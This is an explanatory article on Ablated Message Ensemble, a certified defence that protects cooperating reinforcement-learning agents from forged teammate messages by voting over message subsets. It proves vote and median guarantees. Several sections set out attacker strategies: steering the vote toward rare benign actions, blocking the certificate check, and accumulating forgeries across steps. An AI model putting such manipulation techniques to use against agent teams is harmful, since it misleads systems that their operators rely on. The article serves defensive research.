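# Voting over subsets of messages: certified defence against forged communication between agents

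## Cooperating agents and forged messages

Ablated Message Ensemble (AME) is a method for protecting a team of learning programs, or agents, against false messages. Each agent decides what to do partly from its teammates' reports, so anyone who can rewrite some of the reports can steer it. With AME, the agent chooses an action many times, each time using a different small subset of the reports, and then takes the majority or median of those choices. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and proved limits on what an attacker can achieve against it. The ICLR machine-learning conference accepted the work in 2023 under the title *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Multi-Agent Communication*.

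### Why agents need messages

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes something, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is its policy, here a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. The total usually weights the reward at step t by γ^t, for some γ below 1, so later rewards count a little less than early ones.

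In the cooperative multi-agent setting, several agents act at the same time in a shared world that none of them can fully observe. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the standard formal model, the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). At every step, each agent chooses an action using only its local information. Each agent then receives its own new observation, and the team receives one joint reward. A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one local policy per agent.

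An agent may need information that a teammate can observe but it cannot. Agents share this information by sending messages, and each agent's policy takes its teammates' messages as input along with the agent's own observations.

FoodCollector, one of the games in the experiments of Sun and colleagues, illustrates the dependence. Nine agents, each a different colour, search for food of their own colour in a two-dimensional world with a large round obstacle in the middle and scattered poison. Each episode lasts 200 steps and starts with the agents, food and poison in new random places. An agent loses 0.5 points at every step until it has eaten all its food, and another point whenever it touches poison. An agent that never finds its food therefore ends the episode at −100 or worse.

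Each agent has six short-range sensors that measure the distance to nearby food, the obstacle, the edge of the world and other agents, and detect the colour of any food. At each step the agent moves in one of eight compass directions or stays put. In a second version of the game, actions are continuous, and the agent sets its acceleration as a pair of numbers, each between −0.01 and 0.01.

When the red agent comes across blue food, it sends the blue agent a message of eight numbers between −1 and 1, two for the sender's position and six for the distances its sensors recorded. Every agent keeps the latest message from each of the other eight, so its policy receives 64 numbers on top of its own observations. Messages are the only way the agents cooperate, since each has its own target food and no agent's movements affect another's. Sun and colleagues found that agents trained with messages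 earned much more reward than agents trained without them, and concluded that the agents rely heavily on messages. An attacker can exploit this reliance.

### What the attacker may do

A threat model states what an attacker can and cannot do. Sun and colleagues assume that the agents train together in a safe setting, such as a simulator, where all messages are honest, and that the attack begins only when the trained agents are in use. Each agent receives n messages at each step, and n is 8 in FoodCollector. At every step, the attacker may replace up to C of the n messages to one agent, the victim, with any content. The victim does not know which messages were replaced. The only limit is that C must be less than n/2, so at most three of the eight messages in FoodCollector can be false.

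An attacker might get this kind of power by intercepting a drone's wireless traffic and altering it on the way, or by breaking into a teammate and changing the messages before they leave. Encrypting the channel doesn't help in the second case. A defence that holds against such an attacker also holds against a broken sensor that produces nonsense, because the sensor can do no more damage than the worst message the attacker could choose.

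The attacker cannot alter the victim's own observations, its policy, or the behaviour of its teammates. Sun and colleagues argue that this makes the attack harder to trace. Hijacking a teammate's movements lowers that teammate's reward, which somebody may notice, but when only the messages change, every other agent still behaves normally.

The threat model does not restrict how the attacker chooses the content of its forged messages. It may send random numbers, or it may know the victim's policy and train a network to find the most damaging message at each moment. It may also choose which messages to forge. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, still consider a single victim and use gradients to pick the most vulnerable messages, agents and time steps. In almost all the scenarios they tried, their choice of messages did at least as much damage as a random choice. A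 defence designed only for random attacks would not account for this, but the threat model above does, because it allows any choice of C messages at any step.

The limit on forged messages is set below half because a victim with no other information cannot resolve a tie. If four of the eight messages put the food in the north-east and four put it in the south-west, the victim has no way to tell which four are honest. With five against three, it can at least side with the larger group. Sun and colleagues also defend the limit on practical grounds, because hacking each channel takes resources, an attacker who changed most of the traffic would probably be noticed, and hardware faults usually affect only some of the channels.

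The practical reason seems fair for nine drones with nine separate radios. It looks weaker if all the traffic goes through one relay, because an attacker who takes over the relay controls every message. *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (2023) similarly argues that assuming only a limited number of perturbed channels holds such defences back in complex settings.

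### Small changes and believable lies

Much of the research on fooling neural networks assumes a different attacker, who may change every input but only slightly. *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to messages. Its agents are self-driving vehicles and drones that share intermediate outputs of their neural networks to detect objects together. The attacker sends m + δ in place of the honest message m, where no entry of δ may exceed 0.1 in size. With four vehicles, one of them hostile, the detection score fell from about 90 to 52 out of 100, while random noise of the same size had no effect.

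The remedy was adversarial training, which means training the network on messages the attack has already altered. It worked almost perfectly, returning the score under attack to 90. But Tu and colleagues point out that it requires knowing the threat model in advance, and their results show that protection weakens when the trainer underestimates the attacker. Against three attackers, a network trained against one scored only 75, while a network trained against three scored 88.5.

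An attacker may also be able to change a message without limit. If a teammate at position (0.6, 0.7) in FoodCollector reports food beside it, for example, the attacker could change the position to (−0.8, −0.5). The two coordinates move by 1.4 and 1.2, more than ten times the allowance in the vehicle experiments, so a guarantee for changes of up to 0.1 no longer applies. The false message also looks ordinary, because an honest teammate might have sent the same numbers in another episode. The workshop version of the AME work, *Certifiably Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Communication*, by Sun, Zheng and colleagues, illustrates the point with "Bomb at (3,-1)" and "Gold at (3,-1)", which differ by one word but call for completely different responses from the agent.

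Training against larger changes works only up to a point. Defences against small changes make the policy give the same answer for every message close to the real one. If "close" is widened to cover every possible message, the policy gives the same answer whatever the teammate reports, and the benefit of communication is lost. Inspecting each message in isolation doesn't solve this, because a forged message has the same form as a true one. The victim has to compare messages with each other, as voting over subsets does.

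The small-change attacker alters all the numbers a little, while the forger alters only some of them, but by as much as it likes. With C = 3 in FoodCollector, the forger controls 24 of the 64 message numbers. The defence can use this limit on how many numbers are forged.

### What a certificate is

A defence can count as robust on two different grounds. The first is empirical robustness, which *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022) defines as performance against a set of known attacks. The paper notes that better-informed attacks later weakened many defences that had looked successful. The second is a certificate, which *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) defines as a mathematical proof that the model gives reliable outputs under a stated threat model.

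In the setting here, let m be the list of n honest messages, and let B(m) be the set of all lists that differ from m in at most C places. A certificate for one step is a proof that

for every m′ in B(m), the agent's action on receiving m′ lies in S,

where S is some set of acceptable actions, fixed without reference to the attack. Testing replaces "every m′" with "the m′ we tried". The gap between those is enormous. Even if every forged number had to be exactly 1 or −1, two forged messages out of eight would give the attacker about 1.8 million options at each step, and real messages can take any value in between. Nobody can try them all, so the proof has to work without looking at them.

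*Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) defends agents with a learned message filter, in which one network flags suspicious messages and a second rebuilds what the sender probably meant. The filter was tested on a game in which three predators hunt six prey on a small grid. A trained attacker first cut the team's return, its total reward, by 40% in the easier version and 33% in the harder one, and the filter brought the return back close to its normal level. When Xue and colleagues froze the filter and let the attacker train again, this time against it, the return fell by around 30% and 20%. They then trained the filter against a growing population of attackers, which raised the expected return (in the harder version, from 31.9 to 35.4). This improvement was measured against attackers they had trained, so it does not guarantee the same return against others.

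Two other kinds of defence existed by then. One was adversarial training. The other, from *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020), compares messages with each other. It uses a statistical model, the Gaussian process, of how far reports from nearby agents should agree. Each agent uses the model to estimate how likely each neighbour is to be truthful, and weights the messages accordingly. This made the damage from all but the best-informed attackers negligible.

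None of the three gave a certificate against arbitrary rewriting, and Sun and colleagues describe AME as, to the best of their knowledge, the first certifiable defence against communication attacks in multi-agent reinforcement learning. The claim needs its qualifier because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, older work on robust consensus offers guarantees up to a set number of bad agents, provided the network has enough redundant links. Those methods help agents agree on a common value, but choosing an action is a broader problem.

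When actions are discrete, such as the compass moves, the set S in AME's certificate is the benign action set, which contains every action the policy would choose on some subset of the honest messages. When actions are continuous, S is the range that the benign actions span. The attacker can influence which action in S the agent takes, but cannot make it take an action outside S.

A certified action is not necessarily a good one. *Position* (2025) makes this point about classifiers, where a certificate guarantees that no attack within the limit changes the answer, but not that the answer was right. In FoodCollector, if no teammate has yet found the blue food, the honest messages give the blue agent little useful information, and a certified action may be aimless wandering. Sun and colleagues treat benign actions as good ones because a well-trained policy would probably take good actions when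 nobody is attacking. This is reasonable but depends on the training having gone well. The certificate no longer applies if the attacker forges more than C messages, though the defence may still work.

### Notation

The base policy, which Sun and colleagues call the message-ablation policy, chooses an action from the agent's own observations and one subset of messages. At run time, the agent follows the ensemble policy, which combines the base policy's outputs on many subsets.

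| Symbol | Meaning | In FoodCollector |
|---|---|---|
| N | agents in the team | 9 |
| n = N − 1 | messages one agent receives at each step | 8 |
| C | the most messages the attacker may rewrite at a step | 2 in the main design, 3 at the outer limit |
| k | messages in each subset given to the base policy (the ablation size) | 2 |
| binom(n,k) | different subsets of k messages out of n | 28 |
| D | subsets the agent evaluates when it samples some instead of using all | 28 or fewer |

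C is the number of messages the attacker can forge. The designer chooses k, which is a parameter of the defence and never the number of attackers. Both happen to equal 2 in the main experiments because of the team size, so they are easy to confuse.

A subset is clean if it contains no forged message and contaminated otherwise. If the red agent's message is the only forged one, {red, green} is contaminated and {green, yellow} is clean. The victim cannot tell which subsets are clean, but it can work out how many of each kind there are.

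## How the defence trains and votes

AME trains a neural network, called the base policy, before any attack takes place, then uses the same network for voting once the team is in use.

### Training on random subsets

The designer begins by choosing k, which Sun and colleagues set to 2 in FoodCollector. In a simulator where all messages are honest, every agent then repeats these steps:

1. Collect the n messages from teammates, make an observation and add it to the history of past observations.
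2. Draw k of the n messages at random, with every subset equally likely.
3. Feed the history and the k messages to the base policy, and take the action it outputs.
4. Store the result, including the reward, and let the learning algorithm update the base policy.

The agent makes a new draw at every step, so it may act on the reports of its red and green teammates at one step and on those of yellow and grey at the next. Training in FoodCollector lasted 500 rounds of 4,000 steps, enough for each of the 28 possible pairs to come up tens of thousands of times.

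AME changes only the input to the policy, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can perform the update in step 4. Sun and colleagues mainly used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which improves a policy in small steps. They also combined AME with QMIX, which estimates the value of each agent's actions and merges the estimates into one value for the team. QMIX works only with discrete actions, so they tested it only in the version of FoodCollector with compass moves. With PPO, all nine agents shared a single network, and a label in each agent's observation identified the agent.

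A policy trained on all eight messages can't simply be given fewer at run time, because its network expects a fixed number of inputs. In FoodCollector, an agent's own observation takes up 93 numbers, so a policy that reads all eight messages has 157 inputs, while one that reads two has 109. The designer could fill the empty places with zeros, but a network trained on full lists may choose badly when six of the eight messages are missing. This would undermine the defence, because the certificate is of little use if the base policy handles pairs of honest messages poorly.

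AME trains only one network, whereas many ensemble methods train several and combine their outputs. One is enough because the random draws train it on every pair of messages. Messages from different teammates must list the same quantities in the same order, because the first message slot may hold red's report at one step and yellow's at the next. If red sent temperatures and yellow sent positions, the network could not interpret a number without knowing who had sent it. Sun and colleagues assume a common format, and believe the method could be extended to teams that mix several.

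Ignoring the order of the messages does no harm in FoodCollector. When Sun and colleagues shuffled the eight messages, the undefended policy needed half as many training steps.

Training with AME requires no more computation than ordinary training, since each agent still runs one network once per step. On a poster about the work, Sun and colleagues say that the smaller input also helps efficiency. AME also has no attacker to train, unlike the form of adversarial training they tested for comparison, which switched every 200 rounds between improving the attacker and improving the victim.

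The defence's extra computation comes at run time, when an agent in FoodCollector runs its network 28 times for each decision instead of once. In a team of ten, the agent would run it 36 times. These runs take little compute because the network has only two hidden layers of 64 units each. In a much larger team, an agent can evaluate a random selection of D subsets instead of all of them, but the guarantee then holds only with high probability.

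### Voting at run time

The agents now face a possible attack, and each of them follows the ensemble policy:

1. Collect the n messages, up to C of which may be false, and update the history.
2. List all binom(n,k) subsets of k messages.
3. Run the base policy on each subset, with the same history every time.
4. Combine the resulting actions into one.

When actions are discrete, each subset's action counts as one vote. Writing π for the base policy, τ for the agent's history and s for a subset,

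votes(a) = the number of subsets s for which π(τ, s) = a,

and the agent takes the action with the most votes. The winner needs more votes than any other action, but not more than half of all votes.

Suppose the blue agent in FoodCollector receives eight messages, and an attacker has forged two of them, the ones from the red and green agents. The honest messages report blue food to the north-east, and the forged ones report it to the south-west. Of the 28 possible pairs of messages, 15 contain only honest messages, 12 combine a forged message with an honest one, and one contains both forgeries. The votes below are invented for illustration.

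| Action | Votes from the 15 clean pairs | Votes from the 13 contaminated pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| north-east | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| south-west | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| north | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| stay put | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| east | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can see only the last column. It moves north-east, which received 15 of the 28 votes, without needing to know which messages were false.

Three of the votes for north-east came from contaminated pairs in which the base policy followed the honest message. If the forged messages had swayed all 13 contaminated pairs, south-west would have beaten north-east by 13 votes to 12. The agent could at least have noticed the danger with the vote check, which requires the winner to have more votes than there are contaminated pairs. South-west's 13 votes would have failed the check, while north-east's 15 votes in the table pass it.

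When actions are continuous, two pairs of messages will rarely lead to exactly the same action, so the agent takes the median of each coordinate instead of counting votes. In the version of FoodCollector with accelerations, it takes the median of the 28 eastward values and the median of the 28 northward values.

Suppose the 15 clean pairs give eastward accelerations of 0.005, 0.006 and 0.008, with five pairs for each value, and the attacker makes all 13 contaminated pairs give −0.01, the strongest possible push to the west. The 13 false values come first in sorted order, so the middle two values, the 14th and 15th, are both 0.005 and the agent accelerates east. An average would have given −0.00125 and sent it west.

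If the agent evaluates every subset, its choice involves no random sampling, so an attacker who knows the network and the voting rule cannot wait for a sample that happens to favour the attack.

### From one message at a time to all of them

With k = 1, the base policy uses one message at a time, alongside the agent's own observations. This gives eight votes in FoodCollector, and each forged message can change only one of them, so an attacker who forges three messages leaves five votes unaffected. But the base policy can never combine two messages. If one teammate knew how far east a target lay and another knew how far north, no single vote could use both facts. With k = 2, only one of the 28 pairs would contain both.

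With k = n, the only subset is the full list, so AME takes a single vote and becomes the ordinary undefended policy. One forged message then contaminates the only subset. Between these extremes, one forged message contaminates a fraction k/n of the subsets, which is a quarter of them for pairs drawn from eight messages. A larger k gives the base policy more information for each decision but lets the attacker influence more of the votes.

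### Why honest messages tend to agree

The defence assumes that honest messages contain overlapping information and so usually suggest similar actions. InventoryManager, another of Sun and colleagues' test environments, fits this assumption well. Ten distributors stock three products. At every step, each of 300 buyers asks a randomly chosen distributor for one product, so a distributor serves about 30 buyers. Buyers' preferences follow the same pattern across the market, and a distributor loses reward when its stock doesn't match the demand it meets. The distributors therefore tell each other what their own customers asked for.

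Each honest report is a small sample of the same market. A distributor that combines its own figures with two reports has data on about 90 buyers, and a different pair of reports should lead to a similar order. A pair that includes a forged report may lead to a very different order, but the median limits its effect. The agent loses some precision, since an undefended policy could use the data on all 300 buyers. The median should recover some of that precision, because every report appears in some of the pairs.

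### When only one teammate knows

Sometimes honest messages don't overlap. In FoodCollector, a teammate sends the blue agent a message only after seeing blue food. Early in an episode with no attack, the red agent may be the only one that has seen any and truthfully reported it.

Red's message appears in 7 of the 28 pairs, and for those the base policy sends the blue agent north-east towards the food. The other 21 pairs contain nothing about where the food is, so the base policy can rely only on the agent's own observations. These are the same for all 21 pairs and may well lead to the same exploratory move, such as north. North would then win by 21 votes to 7, and the agent would ignore the one useful report it has received.

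If red's message is instead a forgery, the votes are the same, but the 21 votes for north now protect the agent. A rule based only on how many messages support each action therefore cannot follow a lone truthful message without also following a lone forged one.

Pairs without useful information have so much influence because the base policy must output an action for every pair, and every vote counts equally. Training doesn't correct this, because agents learn to act well on one random pair at a time and never train on the vote itself. Giving more weight to pairs on which the network is confident might keep red's report from being outvoted, but a forger could then craft messages that make the network confident.

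Red's report can still win if no other action gets more than six of the remaining 21 votes. But a lone forger could win the same way, so the result has no certificate. Even one forged message contaminates seven pairs, and the vote check requires more votes than there are contaminated pairs. An action that only red's seven pairs support can therefore never pass the check.

The true report gets more support as more teammates confirm it. At least one of two informed senders appears in 13 of the 28 pairs, and at least one of three appears in 18. If one informative message is enough to decide a pair's vote, three teammates who agree will always win. Three forgers who agree would also win if one forged message were enough.

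In FoodCollector, more teammates report the food as they pass it, so the vote is more likely to delay the blue agent than to keep it from the food permanently, although the delay reduces its reward. The loss would be more serious in a task where no other agent could ever confirm a teammate's report.

In *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested several defences, including AME, on one such task, Treasure Hunt. Each of five agents knows where its own treasure is but cannot collect it, so it has to guide the others there. An agent therefore receives four honest messages about four different treasures. If it judges them one at a time, the four votes may point in four different directions. No two senders know the same location, so the agent has no consensus to find.

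### Checking messages one by one

Sun and colleagues also propose a way to detect forged messages before the vote. The agent runs a base policy trained with k = 1 on each message separately and measures how far each resulting action lies from the median action. In twenty test episodes with two hacked senders and six honest ones, the hacked senders' messages led to larger distances on average. But red's lone true report would also lead to an action far from the median, so an agent that used this test to remove suspicious messages might discard the report before the vote.

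Yu and colleagues argue that an agent should compare each message with what it has observed. If a message places the target at (1,1), but the agent has already searched there and found nothing, the message is probably false. In their method, ADMAC, a network gives each message a reliability between 0 and 1. Each message shifts the agent's preferences among actions in proportion to that reliability. One trusted message can therefore change the decision even if no other message supports it.

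Yu and colleagues report that ADMAC was more robust and performed better than AME and two other methods in Treasure Hunt, a five-agent version of FoodCollector, and a hunting game. Their attacker altered each message with a fixed probability, so at some steps it could corrupt half or more of an agent's messages, which is more than AME was designed to handle. The reliability network is trained on two kinds of forgery, random messages and messages altered to mislead the policy, and there is no proof that it withstands other kinds. An agent's own observations also cannot refute a false report about a place it has never visited. Yu and colleagues accept that an agent cannot accurately judge whether to trust a message completely, so ADMAC reduces the influence of doubtful messages instead of removing them.

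## What a majority vote guarantees for discrete actions

Unlike ADMAC, AME comes with a proof, which is based on counting votes. The proof depends on how many subsets contain forged messages, but not on the content of those messages.

### The vote check and its proof

Suppose the attacker has forged C of the n messages. A clean subset draws all k of its messages from the n − C that the attacker left alone, so there are binom(n−C,k) clean subsets. Every other subset contains at least one forgery, which makes the number of contaminated subsets

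binom(n,k) − binom(n−C,k).

In FoodCollector, with two forgeries and subsets of two, this gives 28 − 15 = 13 contaminated pairs, whichever two messages the attacker picks.

The vote check passes if the winning action has more votes than there are contaminated subsets, so in FoodCollector the winner needs at least 14 of the 28 votes. Sun and colleagues proved that whenever the check passes, the winning action belongs to the benign action set. This is the action certificate for discrete actions, and its proof is short:

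1. Each pair casts one vote, so the 13 contaminated pairs can give the winner at most 13 votes.
2. The winner has at least 14 votes, so at least one of them came from a clean pair.
3. A clean pair holds two messages exactly as their senders wrote them. Given the same pair and the same history with no attack under way, the base policy would choose the same action.
4. The benign action set contains every action that the base policy chooses on some pair of honest messages, so it contains the winner.

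The argument works against an attacker who knows the network, coordinates its forgeries and picks the two most damaging messages. It also works if the attacker forges fewer than C messages, since fewer pairs are then contaminated. If the attacker forges more than C, the second step fails.

The third step requires the base policy to give the same action every time it receives the same input. In the discrete version of FoodCollector, the network outputs a probability for each of the nine moves. If the agent drew its move at random from these probabilities, it could pick any move for any pair, so the benign action set would contain all nine and the certificate would exclude none of them. The agent can avoid this by always taking the most probable move for each pair.

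The limit C also has to be at least as large as the number of forged messages in the list the agent votes on. In FoodCollector, the agent keeps each teammate's latest message until a newer one replaces it, so forgeries from different steps can accumulate. An attacker who forged the red and green messages at one step, and the yellow and grey ones at a later step, could leave four forgeries in the list while never forging more than two per step.

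Sun and colleagues point out that the check is easy to pass when C is much smaller than the team. In a team of 100 agents, for example, two forged messages would appear in only 195 of the 4,851 possible pairs, so a winner with 4% of the votes could pass. In a team of nine, they would appear in 46% of the pairs.

### Steering among benign actions

The certificate keeps the agent within the benign action set, but an attacker can still influence which of those actions it takes. Suppose, again with illustrative votes, that without an attack 26 of the 28 pairs send the blue agent north-east, one sends it north and one sends it east. The attacker forges two messages that appear in neither dissenting pair, and writes them so that all 13 contaminated pairs vote for north.

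| Action | Votes with no attack | Votes from the 15 clean pairs | Votes from the 13 contaminated pairs | Total under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| north-east | 26 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| north | 1 | 1 | 13 | 14 |
| east | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

North wins by one vote and passes the check with exactly 14. The certificate is correct, because one pair of honest messages does lead north. But the agent has switched from a direction that almost every honest pair supported to one that only a single honest pair supported. Sun and colleagues write that the ensemble policy ignores the malicious messages when the check passes. That overstates the theorem, since 13 of north's 14 votes here came from pairs containing a forgery.

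The example is not unusual. If even one of the 15 clean pairs disagrees with the rest, the attacker can add its 13 votes to that pair's one and reach at least a tie. Some ensemble certificates give a stronger guarantee. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026), for example, gives the number of training labels an attacker can flip without changing the prediction. By the arithmetic above, AME could guarantee an unchanged action in FoodCollector only when all 28 honest pairs agree.

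The harm from steering depends on how good the least popular benign actions are. The assumption that benign actions are good is much more plausible for north-east than for north. During training the agent acts on one random pair of messages at each step, so it would go north here about once in 28 times, and a bad move that rare would barely lower its reward. Under attack it could go north every time. If one odd pair of messages confuses the network, an attacker can turn that occasional mistake into a regular one, and the vote check will still pass.

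To do this, the attacker has to know or guess which unpopular action some clean pair supports, and it has to sway all 13 contaminated pairs, 12 of which also contain an honest message. Sun and colleagues consider such worst-case attacks uncommon because real attackers are rarely omniscient. That is probably right for a drone network under casual interference, but it is less reassuring against an attacker who has a copy of the policy, which the threat model allows.

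Smaller subsets give the attacker less influence over the vote. With k = 1, the attacker controls two of the eight votes. If the honest messages give five votes to north-east and one to north, the forgeries can raise north only to three, so north-east still wins. The attacker can force a tie only if another action is within two votes of the leader among the clean messages.

Byzantine consensus, a problem in distributed systems, calls for similar guarantees. A group of processes must agree on a value although some of them may be faulty and behave arbitrarily. *Byzantine-Tolerant Consensus in GPU-Inspired Shared Memory* (2025) distinguishes two guarantees about that value. Strong validity requires that at least one correct process proposed it. Common validity requires only that if all correct processes propose the same value, the group chooses it. If the correct processes disagree, common validity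 allows the group to choose a value that none of them proposed.

If clean pairs count as correct processes, AME's majority vote meets the weaker requirement in FoodCollector without any check, because the 15 clean pairs, when unanimous, always outvote the 13 contaminated ones. A vote that passes the check also meets the stronger requirement. Neither requirement stops a faulty minority from deciding which of several correct proposals wins.

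The certificate also rules out few moves when the honest messages lead to many different ones. If the 28 honest pairs lead to eight of the nine possible moves, a passed check rules out only the ninth. The agent can't measure this during an attack, because it would need the original messages to work out the benign action set. A designer could measure it in the simulator by running the base policy on all 28 pairs at each step and counting the different moves. The certificate would be informative if the set were small at most steps, though it would still be worth checking what the rarest moves in the set do.

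### When an attacker can block the check

A check is sound if it passes only when the winning action is benign. The proof shows that the vote check is sound as long as the attacker forges at most C messages. A check must also be available, meaning that it passes often enough to be useful, and the attacker has much more influence over availability than over soundness.

An attacker with full control over the contaminated pairs can block the check in FoodCollector unless at least 14 of the 15 clean pairs agree. To block it, the attacker has to keep every action below 14 votes. If 13 clean pairs choose north-east, the attacker can make the 13 contaminated pairs vote for staying put, so that both actions have 13 votes and the check fails. If 14 clean pairs choose north-east, that action already has enough votes to pass, and the forged messages cannot change those votes.

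The table applies the same reasoning to an agent that receives eight messages. Its figures are calculated from the formula for contaminated subsets, not taken from Sun and colleagues' experiments.

| Forged messages (C) | Messages per subset (k) | All subsets | Clean | Contaminated | Votes needed to pass | Clean votes that guarantee a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 2 of 7 |
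| 1 | 2 | 28 | 21 | 7 | 8 | 8 of 21 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 of 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 28 | 15 | 13 | 14 | 14 of 15 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 of 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 28 | 10 | 18 | 19 | impossible |

Against two forgeries, an agent that uses one message at a time needs only three clean votes for the same action. If the six honest messages suggest at most two different actions, one action must get at least three votes, so the check is certain to pass. If the agent uses pairs of messages, two dissenting clean votes are enough to let the attacker make the check fail. The setting in Sun and colleagues' main experiments, k = 2 against C = 2, is therefore close to the limit of what the check can guarantee.

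Against three forgeries, the ten clean pairs cannot reach 19 votes on their own, so the attacker can always block the check. An action may still collect 19 votes or more if the forgeries are poorly made and enough contaminated pairs follow the honest message they contain. Its certificate is then as valid as any other, so Sun and colleagues are slightly too pessimistic about discrete actions when they describe the theoretical guarantees as no longer holding in this case.

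Smaller teams can tolerate fewer forged messages. Yu and colleagues tested AME in teams of five, where each agent receives four messages. One forged message appears in three of the six possible pairs, so an action needs four votes to pass the check, and the three clean pairs can't supply them. A single forger could therefore block the check at every step. If each vote used one message instead of a pair, the check would be guaranteed to pass whenever two of the three honest messages supported the same action.

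The designer can estimate availability before deployment. Sun and colleagues suggest measuring the winner's votes during training, and training both the base policy and the messages to raise that number. They expect high counts in environments where one direction is clearly best. Training includes no forged messages, so the count measured there must be high enough to survive an attack. To guarantee a pass against any two forgeries, at least 27 of the 28 honest pairs must agree. If two pairs dissent, the attacker can forge two messages that appear in neither, which leaves 13 agreeing clean pairs out of 15, one too few. With k = 1, only five of the eight honest messages need to agree.

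A real attacker may not control every contaminated pair, so the check will probably pass more often than in the worst case. Sun and colleagues measured reward in their experiments, and the pass rate can't be worked out from that.

### What the agent can do when the check fails

The check needs only the votes the agent has just counted and an assumed value of C, so the agent can run it at every step with almost no extra computation. In AME as Sun and colleagues define it, however, the agent takes the action with the most votes whether or not the check passes. The result determines only whether that action has a certificate.

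A failed check doesn't mean that the action is bad or that anyone is attacking. Suppose north-east is the right move and gets votes from 12 clean pairs and one contaminated pair, while the other votes are scattered over several moves. North-east has a clear lead, but its 13 votes are one short of passing the check. Honest disagreement can also make the check fail when no messages are forged. Sun and colleagues therefore call the check sufficient but not necessary for robustness, and report that AME stays robust in practice without it. Their rule does go wrong when all 13 contaminated pairs vote for south-west and 12 clean pairs vote for north-east, because the agent then follows the forged messages even though the check failed.

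Certified image classifiers can often abstain instead of answering. *Robust Privacy* (2026) describes classifiers that abstain when they cannot certify their top answer with enough confidence, and notes that hiding these abstentions would overstate the guarantee. Its tests against actual attacks require the classifier to always return a label, because an attack might otherwise fail only because the classifier abstained. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) studies an algorithm that may also abstain, and proves that its worst-case safety bound improves in direct proportion to how often it abstains.

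An agent in FoodCollector can't abstain, because the environment advances whether or not it chooses an action. The closest equivalent is to stay put, but an attacker who could block the check throughout an episode would then leave the agent with −100 points. The agent would never be harmed by following a forged message, but it would do about as badly as one that never finds its food. Staying put makes more sense where a wrong move does far more harm than a delay, as it might for a drone near a building.

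A better fallback for FoodCollector would be a second policy that uses only the agent's own observations, which the attacker cannot alter. At every step, whether or not the check passed, the agent would then take either a benign action or the action it would have chosen with no messages. The attacker could still decide when the agent falls back. Sun and colleagues trained agents without messages for comparison, so designers already know how to train such a policy. In their experiments, strong attacks sometimes reduced the reward of undefended agents below that of agents that never communicated.

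The fallback would discard useful messages even when nobody attacks. Suppose only two teammates have seen the blue food, and the 13 pairs that contain at least one of their truthful reports vote for north-east. If the other 15 pairs scatter their votes, AME's usual rule chooses north-east, but the fallback ignores the reports because two forgers could have produced the same count. Yu and colleagues found that AME performed poorly in their games even with no attack, and falling back to no messages would discard still more information.

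Even if the set of actions at each step is safe, some sequences of those actions may not be sensible. An attacker who blocks the check at every second step might make the agent alternate between following its teammates north-east and exploring south-west on its own. The agent would waste time, although neither move is unreasonable by itself. The same problem affects any attempt to turn certificates for single actions into a bound on reward.

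ADMAC has a gentler fallback. Before it weighs any message, the agent computes a preference for each action from its own observations and history. If every message looks unreliable, the agent makes roughly the choice it would have made alone. One doubtful message doesn't force it to discard the others, as a failed vote check would.

AME could also try a different subset size before giving up on the messages. Sun and colleagues propose training several base policies with different values of k and switching between them, using a smaller k when the agent needs more robustness and a larger k when the winner has too few votes. Larger subsets might help if honest pairs disagree because each holds too little information, but they make certification harder under attack. With k = 3 and two forgeries, 36 of the 56 subsets are contaminated, so the winner needs 37 votes. The attacker can always prevent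 that because only 20 subsets are clean.

Voting over single messages instead of pairs lowers the requirement to three votes out of eight. An agent can try the pairs first, then the single messages, and accept whichever result passes. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because each check is a proof by counting, with no probability of error that could build up over repeated attempts. However, the two base policies are different networks with different benign action sets, so the second certificate only guarantees an action that the single-message policy would choose on some honest message. That policy may be worse at finding food. In FoodCollector, the second check would take eight more runs of a small network at each step where the first check fails.

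## What a median guarantees for continuous actions

For continuous actions the ensemble policy takes the median of each coordinate, and its certificate depends on a condition that involves no votes. Sun and colleagues require only that more than half of all subsets are clean:

binom(n−C,k) > ½ · binom(n,k).

The clean-majority condition holds in FoodCollector with two forged messages and k = 2, because 15 of the 28 pairs of messages are clean, one more than half. With three forged messages, only 10 pairs are clean, and the condition fails.

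### Why the median stays in range

Sun and colleagues explain the idea with five numbers. If three of them are known, the median of all five cannot lie below the smallest of the three or above the largest, whatever the other two are. The proof for FoodCollector takes one coordinate at a time, starting with the eastward acceleration:

1. Let h be the highest eastward value that any clean pair proposes. All 15 clean values are then at most h.
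2. Sort all 28 values. Since at least 15 of them are at most h, the 14th and 15th smallest are both at most h.
3. The median is the midpoint of the 14th and 15th values, so it is at most h.
4. The same argument from the other end shows that the median is at least the lowest clean value.
5. The northward coordinate works in the same way.

The 13 contaminated values never enter the argument, so the attacker's choice of content makes no difference.

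If exactly half of the pairs of messages are clean, the median can fall outside the clean range. In a team of five, one forged message contaminates three of an agent's six pairs. If the three clean pairs give 0 and the attacker drives the other three to 0.01, the median is the midpoint of the third and fourth values, 0.005, which is outside the clean range.

Every clean proposal is also a benign action. The action a therefore satisfies, in each coordinate,

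lowest benign value ≤ a ≤ highest benign value.

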